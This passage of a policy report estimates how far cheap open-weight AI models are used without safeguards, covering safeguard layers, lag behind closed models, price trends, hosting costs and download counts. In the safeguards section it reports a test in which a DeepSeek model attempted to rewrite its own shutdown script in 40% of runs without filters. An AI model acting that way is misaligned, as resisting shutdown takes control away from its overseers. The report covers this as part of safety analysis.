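# Cheap open-weight AI models: estimating where near-frontier capability is used without safeguards, and weighing that against wider access

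## Open-weight models, safeguards and the question to be estimated

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses, so customers use it over the internet without receiving the weights. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. The best-known open-weight families come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot (which makes Kimi). American ones include Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

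For an official or reporter trying to keep track of AI, open-weight and closed models differ mostly in who can see how they are used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the requests, block some of them and close accounts. Nobody can do this when the model is a file on someone else's computer, and the developer can't recall the file. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists this irreversibility among the distinctive risks of open weights. It also notes that open weights let people who could never afford to train a model study one, adapt it to a minority language, or keep sensitive data on their own machines. In early 2026, it put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

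As open-weight models improve and get cheaper, capable AI may be spreading to places where nobody reviews or monitors its use. Nobody directly measures how far it has spread or whether the harm outweighs the benefits of wider access, so both have to be estimated.

### Weights, tokens and derivatives

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds the model text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions, which results in a set of files. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

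A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek (2026), in its terms of use, describes its models as predicting the next token from the input. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again until the answer is complete. Engineers call this process inference, and sellers usually price it per million tokens. Copying the model files costs almost nothing, but every run costs money for chips and electricity.

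The files can be very large. *DeepSeek V4*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gives the sizes for DeepSeek's April 2026 release. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 865 GB, and the smaller V4-Flash takes up 160 GB. An August update increased Pro to 893 GB, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026). Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, which reduces the computation, but the machine still has to store the rest. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 GB of memory. The licence lets anyone run these models, but most people don't have the hardware at home, so they tend to run smaller models or compressed copies that store each weight less precisely.

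Anyone with the files can also continue training the model. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less data and computing than the original training run. The result is a derivative, as is a compressed or otherwise altered copy. Developers in Uganda, for example, built a multilingual model called Sunflower on top of Qwen 3. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, reports more than 150,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Training a new model on another model's answers, called distillation, doesn't produce a derivative in this sense, because the new model doesn't contain the old weights. It may still pick up much of the old model's ability, which makes it hard to trace how models are related.

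Most of these models aren't open source, though people often call all of them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, published an *Open Source AI Definition* that requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, so releasing the weights alone doesn't qualify. Munga, in an otherwise clear account, wrongly says that users of open-weight models receive the full training data. DeepSeek, for example, doesn't supply it. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, scores the company on a long list of disclosures. It gives DeepSeek no points for naming its main sources of public, licensed or human-made data, and one for describing its synthetic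 data.

The distinction is important to scientists who want to reproduce a model, but much less important to the question here, because a person needs neither the training data nor the training code to run a model without supervision or train away its refusals.

### Three routes to the same model

The simplest way to use an open-weight model is through the developer's own app, website or API (an interface through which other software sends requests). The user doesn't handle the weights, even if they are public. DeepSeek, for example, runs the model itself, requires an account and, according to its privacy policy (DeepSeek, 2026), stores personal data in China. The policy doesn't cover apps that other companies build on the API. Someone chatting with a shopping assistant may be using DeepSeek without knowing it, under rules written by the assistant's maker.

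A third-party host downloads the weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access. The registry in *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of companies that serve models, includes large cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, firms that design their own chips, such as Groq and Cerebras, and a few decentralised networks. Routers such as OpenRouter pass each request to one of several hosts, so the host may know little about the person using the model. People also share accounts and resell access, which is why providers write rules on both. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) catalogues 513 open-source projects that exploit free inference across 64 services.

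Self-hosting means running the weights on hardware the user owns or rents. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the software that hobbyists use to run models locally, lists what this requires besides the downloaded weights: file formats the software can load, scripts to convert them, and an inference program. Much of this passes through Hugging Face, the one point where outsiders can observe the process. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or re-uploaded.

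*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed discussions from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Members wanted privacy, reliability, room to experiment and a way around what they saw as censorship. The steep learning curve put others off. These members are enthusiasts, so their reasons may not apply to organisations, for which self-hosting can be a careful choice or a careless one. A hospital or ministry, for example, might self-host because it can't lawfully send its records to anyone else.

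DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Approval for the app therefore doesn't clear a model for download.

### Four layers of safeguards

In this report, a safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use. Sorting safeguards by who applies them shows which ones remain when a user accesses the model a different way.

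The developer applies the earliest layer of safeguards in training, by filtering dangerous material out of the data and teaching the model to refuse certain requests. This is the only layer included in the model file, and users can undo it with further training. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can be ten times more effective against this kind of tampering than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. Most users will never try to remove the safeguards, but security people worry about the few who will and about anyone who downloads the modified models they publish.

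The next layer of safeguards is whoever runs the servers. DeepSeek's terms, for example, let it review users' behaviour by technical means, ban uses including sexual chatbots and instructions for crimes, and let it suspend accounts or report people to the authorities. The terms don't show how often DeepSeek uses these powers. Stanford CRFM credits it with describing its enforcement process but gives it no credit for statistics on how often it enforces. Safeguards at this layer can still make a real difference. ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

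A host cannot see how a model is used outside its own servers. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on child abuse material and sexual images made or shared without consent, notes that developers can ask for contact details and a signed use policy before a download. This gives them a list of who obtained the model, but no way to enforce anything afterwards.

The organisation using the model, such as a bank, clinic or school district, can also restrict what the model has access to, keep logs, and have a person check decisions before they take effect. DeepSeek's terms require human review where output could materially affect someone's credit, job, housing or medical care. They place the liability on the customer, who alone determines whether the review happens.

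In principle, the law applies on every route, since fraud is illegal whatever software is used. The newer rules written for powerful AI apply more narrowly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the thresholds that governments have adopted, such as the European Union's presumption of systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and finds that they impose duties on training a model but none on running it. (The EU's AI Act does contain separate duties for organisations that deploy AI in high-risk areas such as hiring.) The paper also reviews twenty ways to govern models while they run. Commercial providers already have working technology for fifteen of them, but these tools rely on the deployer's cooperation and are less effective when people run models locally.

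Derivatives also make it harder to tell which models a legal restriction covers. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe an October order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. They couldn't tell whether the order covers models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs.

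| Safeguard | Developer's app or API | Third-party host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Yes | Yes, unless the host serves an altered derivative | Yes at download; the user can remove it |
| Host's monitoring and bans | Yes, by the developer | Yes, under the host's own rules | No outside host; an organisation can monitor its own staff |
| Deploying organisation's checks | Only if an organisation is involved | Only if an organisation is involved | Only if an organisation is involved |
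| Law | Yes; the developer and user are both identifiable | Yes; may span several countries | Yes, but use is hard to detect |

The table shows what can exist. A host on the middle route might filter every request or none of them.

Two people may both say they use DeepSeek, one through the phone app and the other through one of its smaller models, downloaded to a home computer. If the app user asks for a sexually explicit chatbot, the request breaks the terms, the company's filters may catch it, and the company may close the account. The other person has no account to close, and DeepSeek never sees what they type. Stanford CRFM records that the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, "with no prohibited uses". If the download is a derivative that somebody has trained to stop refusing requests, the model's own training offers little protection either.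 A survey would count both people as DeepSeek users, while an app-store ranking would include only the first and a download count only the second. DeepSeek publishes no figures on its volume of use or its users' countries that would help distinguish these two kinds of use.

Unlike the app user, the home user also has a conversation that nobody else can read. A fair estimate has to account for both facts.

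### The claim as a chain

Hopes and worries about cheap open-weight models rest on the same sequence. Capable AI gets cheaper, so use grows, some of it in countries and sectors that had little before. Safeguards are absent there, and harm or benefit follows that wouldn't otherwise have happened. People tend to argue about the falling cost and the eventual harm or benefit, and assume the steps in between.

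To show that cost has fallen, an analyst needs to compare the price of the same quality of output at two dates. Comparing this year's flagship with last year's mixes a price change with a quality change. For self-hosting, the price has to include the hardware and the time of whoever keeps the model running.

Showing that lower prices increased use requires counts over time and a reason to think price caused the growth. The cause is hard to establish because the models improved over the same months that they got cheaper, and people also choose open models for reasons unrelated to price, as the Reddit users did. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, for example, chose Google's Gemma for newer work only partly because of cost. Gemma cost about the same to train as Qwen 3, but according to Munga, the smaller Gemma models needed less computing power to run, fitted on phones and could handle speech,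 which matters where fewer people read.

Evidence that use has spread has to separate new users from existing users who switched models. If a company in Ohio replaces a closed model with a cheaper open-weight one, open-weight traffic rises but AI use has not spread. The company may have lost a layer of monitoring, though, so the switch belongs in the estimate of missing safeguards but not in the estimate of spread. An analyst who looks only at new countries will miss such cases.

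The absence of safeguards is the part of the estimate that people most often take for granted. Whether a country has an AI law doesn't show whether safeguards are in use there. A ministry in a country without one may be using a heavily filtered model on a large American cloud, while a teenager in Brussels runs an altered model at home. An estimate needs evidence for each access route and each layer of protection: what the host's rules are and whether it enforces them, how the model behaves with the filters off, what the deploying organisation checks, which law applies, and who would notice a breach.

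The harms and benefits of a release both need to be compared with what would have happened without it. Researchers call the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow its marginal risk. The right comparison depends on the user. Someone who left a monitored closed model has lost protections, while someone who had no AI has gained a tool along with its dangers. Likewise, a clinic that could have bought a cheap closed model gained only the difference between the two models. Bengio and colleagues warn against applying this test one release at a time, because each new model may add only a little risk over the last and the total can still become large.

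## How close open models come to the frontier, and what they cost to run

Cheap AI changes little unless it is good enough to use, so the first step is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones and what a given quality of output costs. Officials and reporters usually quote one number for each, such as "four months behind" or "90% cheaper". Both numbers are based on good research, but they vary widely depending on the test, date and pair of models chosen.

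### Counting the days

Lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, an analyst takes the open model's score on a test, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high on the same test, and counts the days between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for releases since 2024, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs new models through a common set of tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model in the intervening 29 days.

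Open models' lag behind the frontier grows by a day each day and drops when a better open model comes out, so launch-day figures show it at its lowest. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the company planned to release them on 27 July. If Moonshot kept to that date and no better open model appeared before K3.1 Pro, the lag reached about 195 days by early November and averaged about 145 days, or nearly five months, over those hundred days. A newspaper could accurately have reported a lag of two, three or five months that autumn, depending on how it measured the lag.

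The analyst also has to decide which release date to use. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before anyone could download it. Counting from that date gives 52 days. The download date is the right one for estimating use without safeguards, because until then every request went through Moonshot's servers.

Raschka compares only public models, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, so a buyer who rules out Chinese models faces a lag of about six months.

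Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. It had earlier put the gap at three months and about 7 points. The point figures don't show that the gap widened, because the index's scale changed between the two estimates. Epoch likened the earlier 7 points to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the May 2026 data.

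A difference of a point or two can also change a single model's measured lag by months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Closed models therefore passed Kimi's level between those two releases, five to eight months before Kimi K2.6 came out. If Kimi had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would count as the match and the lag would exceed eight months. Epoch's margin of error on Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range wider than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An average over several releases is therefore a better measure than the lag of one model.

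### A different test gives a different lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, covers only hacking skill. AISI cares about the lag because defenders can use the time to prepare. In July 2026 it compared models on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, with difficulty ranging from a beginner with some technical background to an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

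The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into step by step. The one AISI describes has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track during a long task. From both tests, AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured for models released between January and September 2025.

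AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. The difference is larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI put it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

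On those results, hacking looks like the area where open models come closest to the frontier, but not on Epoch AI's figures. Its summary page, *Open-weight models*, puts open models six to seven months behind on cyber as of October 2026, compared with four months on its general index in May. Differences in tests and timing may each explain part of this. AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its own result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. The leading open model in Epoch's figures, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all the improvement from further training, according to a company passage quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

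| Open-weight model | Test | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December | Raschka |
| Best open models, 2026 average | General index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
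| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months | CAISI, reported by Digital Watch |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The measured gap also depends heavily on whether a benchmark's questions are public. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found open models roughly four to six months behind closed models on the nine with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions the testers keep private. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold, usually set every five percentage points, and an open model passing the same one.

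Open models lag further behind the frontier on private tests than on public ones, probably because public questions leak into training data or because developers tune the models to well-known tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) offers some indirect support. It checked nine older benchmarks for signs of leakage and found a suspicious pattern in six, though the check covered models of all kinds. The lag on private tests may also be overstated, though it's hard to say by how much. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and some hosts serve a slightly broken copy. Closed developers have also had some exposure to a few of the "private" sets, which would make their models pass the thresholds early. Still, the work that a clinic or a criminal brings to a model is presumably more like an unseen question than a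 famous one, so the longer lag seems the better guide to practical ability.

Even two indices from one company can rank models differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Willison reports that it scored 55 at launch on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, did better.

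A model can also be only a short time behind the frontier and still be much less capable. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The model was also tested on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved on 20 of the 41. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind in general, and noted that more progress now happens in a month than it used to. Estimates of lag in months should therefore also include the current difference in capability.

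Even so, the best open models were frontier-adjacent at release on every measure above, including the private benchmarks. An open-weight model is frontier-adjacent here if it matches a score that the best public closed model first reached within the past twelve months. Open models don't stay frontier-adjacent for long. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in April 2026, so by early December the original version was about 15 months behind on CAISI's measure and about 12 on AISI's short tasks. People may well go on using it for years, so anyone counting the use of frontier-adjacent models has to check dates as well as model names.

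### What a fixed amount of ability costs

Prices can only be compared at equal quality. Suppose a model that scores 60 on some test costs $8 per million tokens. The next year its price is unchanged, a new model scoring 70 also costs $8, and another new model scoring 60 costs $3. Someone who tracks only the top model's price, or only the old model's, would see no change, even though the price of a score of 60 has fallen from $8 to $3.

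Economists handle this with a quality-adjusted price index, which estimates how the price would have changed if quality had stayed the same. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) built one in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, using OpenRouter's weekly records from February 2024 to October 2026.

1. For every model on sale in a week, they recorded the price, the number of tokens it served, and the traits that buyers pay for: its score across many benchmarks, its speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it reasons before answering, and whether its weights are open.
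2. They fitted an equation of the form log(price) = value of the traits + week term + error, giving heavily used models more weight. The first part captures the fact that a better or faster model costs more in any week.
3. The week term is whatever the traits leave unexplained. If it is lower in June than in January, a model with identical traits costs less in June. Converting the week terms back from logarithms gives the index.

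The index falls by 71% a year, which means the price halves in a little under seven months. If that continued, work that costs $10 now would cost $2.90 in a year and about $0.84 in two years.

Buyers' average price per token fell much more slowly, by 17% a year. After a year, a token of the original quality cost 29% of its starting price, while the average token cost 83%, nearly three times as much. The gap arose because buyers took most of the saving in the form of better models. These figures don't show whether lower prices also led them to use more tokens.

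Almost none of the fall came from price cuts. Zhang and colleagues also followed each model's own price over time and found a fall of only 14% a year. When they weighted the models by use, prices rose by about 11% a year, because the sellers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, ended their launch discounts. Customers have to switch to new models to get the savings, so a hospital that spent six months checking one model before using it won't see the 71% fall by staying with it.

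| What the index follows | Yearly fall | $10 after one year | $10 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, weighted by use (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | $2.90 | $0.84 |
| Same quality, all listings equal (Zhu) | 40% | $6.00 | $3.60 |
| Average price paid per token (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% | $8.30 | $6.89 |
| Each model's own price (Zhang and colleagues) | 14% | $8.60 | $7.40 |

Zhu's estimate, in the second row, applies the same general method to different data, with 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores covering January 2025 to July 2026. Its margin of error runs from 10% to 59% a year, and other reasonable ways of handling errors in the scores give central figures from 29% to 59%. When Zhu dropped the six benchmarks that showed signs of leakage, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in price was slower. A price index depends on how far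 apart models are on the scale as well as on their order, and the distances are much less certain than the order.

Some of the difference between 71% and 40% comes from weighting. Zhu counts every listing equally, and in a check on 56 models, weighting by use made the fall considerably steeper. The period also matters, because half of the total decline Zhu found happened in two months, February and September 2025, as cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the price records.

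Zhu's index then rose slightly from January to July 2026, with a margin of error from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. A decline of 40% a year would have cut the price by about a quarter over those seven months, which is outside that range, so the pause in the decline looks real on these data. It may only mean that no strong, cheap model came out in those months, but anyone who extends the 71% line into 2027 is assuming more such releases.

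Studies that track only the cheapest model above a fixed score report much faster price falls, and these are the figures newspapers report. Zhu cites estimates of five to ten times a year, about thirteen times, and nine to 900 times depending on the score. The lowest price is a fair measure of who can afford AI at all, since a poor buyer needs only one cheap offer. But Zhu found that the lowest price fell by only about 37% a year among models above the middle of the January 2025 range, and by about 57% among those in the top quarter.

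A cheaper token also doesn't guarantee a cheaper answer. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they reply, and the customer usually pays for those tokens too. If a model's tokens cost 40% less but it uses twice as many, the answer costs 20% more. thezvi notes that Kimi K3's published scores all came from its highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than comparable tests of closed models. Zhu tried to measure the quality-adjusted price per completed task and couldn't establish that it had fallen. The test was weak because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to earlier months, so it doesn't show that task prices held steady either.

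Flagship prices may not be falling the way prices for cheaper models are. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into three price brackets and found that prices halved in about 1.1 years in the cheapest and 1.55 years in the middle, with no steady fall among flagships. The evidence is thin, because the trends rest on 62 hand-picked prices, and sorting models by price before measuring how prices change limits how far prices in any bracket can move. But the flagship result is consistent with closed developers' practice of replacing a top model with a better one at a similar price.

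### The open discount depends on the model

In the summary of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report that open models are about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured ability. They compared input-token prices at equal benchmark scores for 152 models on sale in December 2025. The estimate discussed in the paper is 87%, and it ranges from 85% to 91% depending on what else they hold constant. It is an average over the whole market, including many small models that nobody would choose for difficult work.

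In AISI's tests, the savings from using an open model varied widely. On hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a saving of 98%. In the other pair, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, a saving of 60%. A long attempt on the network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual bills may have differed. The per-task comparison covers only tasks that both models always solve, so it leaves out the cost of retries when the cheaper model fails.

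The discount has been smaller still for the most capable open models. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, which it beat on a general ranking of text models, according to Axios. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. In October 2026, when its weights were about to become public, it cost the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

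One reason may be size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro, and holding them takes more hardware, which adds to the cost. Another may be that Moonshot was the only seller at launch. Competition from other hosts comes later, and Demirer and colleagues found that open models change price more often than closed ones and tend to get cheaper. They also found that prices for the same open model vary widely between hosts, with a standard deviation sometimes larger than the average price. A quoted price for an open model is therefore of little use without the host and date.

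The discount matters to the estimate because it shows where people could plausibly leave monitored closed models to save money. For routine work that V4-Pro can handle, the saving is very large. For work that needs the very best open model, an organisation switching in late 2026 would have needed a reason other than price, such as keeping its data in-house.

### Hardware for the largest models

Self-hosting replaces the price per token with the price of a machine that can hold the whole model in fast memory. DeepSeek V4-Pro's files are already heavily compressed, at a little over half a byte per parameter. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for any one token, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At DeepSeek's ratio, GLM-5.2 would take up roughly 410 GB and Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly 1,650 GB. If a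 developer stores each weight more precisely, the size can double.

Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 GB of memory, some of which has to stay free for the text the model is working on. Companies usually rent these chips in servers of eight, and rents vary by country, contract and month. The table below assumes a round $3 per chip per hour, which an analyst should replace with a current quote.

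| Model | Approximate size | H200 chips needed | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 410 GB | 4 | $12 | $8,760 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 893 GB | 8 | $24 | $17,520 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,650 GB | 16 | $48 | $35,040 |

Self-hosting is a bad deal for most users. A company that uses Kimi with three input tokens for every output token, the mix Zhu uses, pays an average of $4 per million tokens at the launch price. Running Kimi on its own machines would break even at about 8.8 billion tokens a month, or more than four million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. Self-hosting compares even worse with DeepSeek's low prices. The monthly rent for a V4-Pro server would buy nearly 15,000 of AISI's network-attack attempts from DeepSeek at list price, and one server might not complete that many in a month.

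Hosts can charge so little because many customers share one copy of the model. A machine big enough to store the model sits mostly idle with a single user, but a host can use the spare capacity for other customers' requests. Anyone who self-hosts a very large model is therefore usually paying extra for privacy, control or the absence of monitoring. When an organisation rents a large server for a small amount of work, an analyst can reasonably ask which of these it is paying for.

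Despite the monthly totals, someone who needs such a model only briefly could still afford to rent a server for it. At the assumed rent, a V4-Pro server costs about $1,150 for a weekend, which a small criminal group or a university lab could afford. Buying the hardware is harder to afford, and rising memory prices in 2026 made it more expensive, since the machine mainly needs enough memory to hold the model's huge weights file.

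### What fits on a home computer

Smaller models avoid most of this. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, has 31 billion parameters, so at DeepSeek's level of compression it needs about 17 GB of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card with room to spare. Models of that size are well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less before.

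If that still held in December 2026, a gaming PC could now run a model close to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. CAISI rated the best open-weight model of June 2026 as only about as good as GPT-5.2. Epoch's finding needs checking, because it predates both the big jumps in closed models in April 2026 and the rise in memory prices. It also rests on benchmarks, and the difference between public and private questions applies to small models too.

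## Counting use with downloads and token traffic

Price and hardware determine who could run a capable open-weight model. The two main public sources for estimating how many people actually do are Hugging Face, which publishes download counts for each model, and OpenRouter, which routes requests to many hosts and publishes the number of tokens each model handles. Neither company designed its figures to measure unsupervised use, so both need substantial correction.

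### What one download means

Hugging Face hosts model files and records each download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any web request to the address that serves the files, including automated requests. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a post in Interconnects, the newsletter behind the same project, calls the count "a very noisy metric" but still the best available.

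Automated testing is a large source of overcounting. Software teams test their programs many times a day, and a test may download a model just to check that the program can load it. vLLM, which many organisations use to run models, automatically downloads OPT-125M, a tiny model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. If a company runs such a test 50 times a day, each time on a machine with no saved copy of the model, it adds 18,250 downloads a year without anyone using the model.

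Download counts understate use when one copy serves many people. If a hospital downloads a model once and runs it on its own servers for 5,000 staff, Hugging Face records one download. Cloud companies also keep their own copies. According to Interconnects, the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese one, so a programmer using Composer was probably using a Chinese open-weight model without adding to that model's download count. Hugging Face also doesn't count downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

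Downloads tend to exaggerate the use of small models compared with large ones. Testers prefer small models because they load quickly, while a very large model needs a server, and whoever pays for that server probably has many users.

### Two billion downloads, and how many of them are people

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They leave out image generators and models that only sort or index text, whose downloads can dominate the figures but are weak evidence of how far advanced AI has spread. By March 2026, cumulative downloads had reached 2.04 billion, six times the 339 million of a year earlier. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 1.15 billion, up from 97 million, and those from American developers for 723 million, up from 177 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. These figures are grouped by the developer's country, and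 the users may be anywhere.

The sixfold growth probably overstates growth in use. Lambert and Brand removed unexplained spikes from the figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones, so any spikes since then count as growth. They also give a second total of over 3 billion for the same models and period, which presumably includes the spikes they removed. Any percentage calculated from these totals depends on which one the analyst uses.

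Access to Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025 allowed Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) to make a stricter count in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. It covers 851,000 models of every kind and records at most one download per user, per model, per day. Under that rule, the company with 50 tests a day adds 365 downloads a year instead of 18,250. Most of the analysis also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. The company's tests would then drop out of the count once the model was more than a year old.

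The stricter count is 2.2 billion downloads, while Lambert and Brand report a raw total of over 3 billion for about 1,500 models. The two counts cover different periods, but a good part of the raw total must be repeat requests.

The method also changes the apparent balance between countries:

| Count | What it covers | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, all requests to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
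| Longpre and colleagues, public figures | Popular new models, 2025 | 44% | 28% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Downloads over the previous year | 41% | Not given |
| Longpre and colleagues, strict count | Models created in the year to August 2025 | 17% | 16% |

The public figures in the table come from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, a news article on the Longpre study, and the 41% comes from Hugging Face's spring report (2026). The public version of the Longpre data removes repeat requests less thoroughly than the internal version, which probably explains much of the drop from 44% to 17%. Chinese developers lead in every count that covers both countries, but by between 1 and 21 percentage points, so an official can rely on the finding that they lead but should be wary of quoting the margin.

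In the strict count, unaffiliated individuals accounted for 34% of downloads of new models, and international or online groups for another 24%. The largest single account was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6% and Qwen with 4.6%. The lmstudio-community account republishes other developers' models in compressed form for LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. Because the strict count credits those copies to the account that repackaged them, it understates the shares of Chinese and American developers.

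These repackaged copies may be the most important part of the data for estimating use without safeguards, because the people who download them mostly run models at home, with no host to monitor them. But Lambert and Brand's list consists of mainline models, and their count of derivatives excludes repackaged copies to avoid inflating it. That is sensible for comparing developers, but it means the best-known download total probably misses many of the home users an official would most want to count.

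### Small models and a fairer comparison

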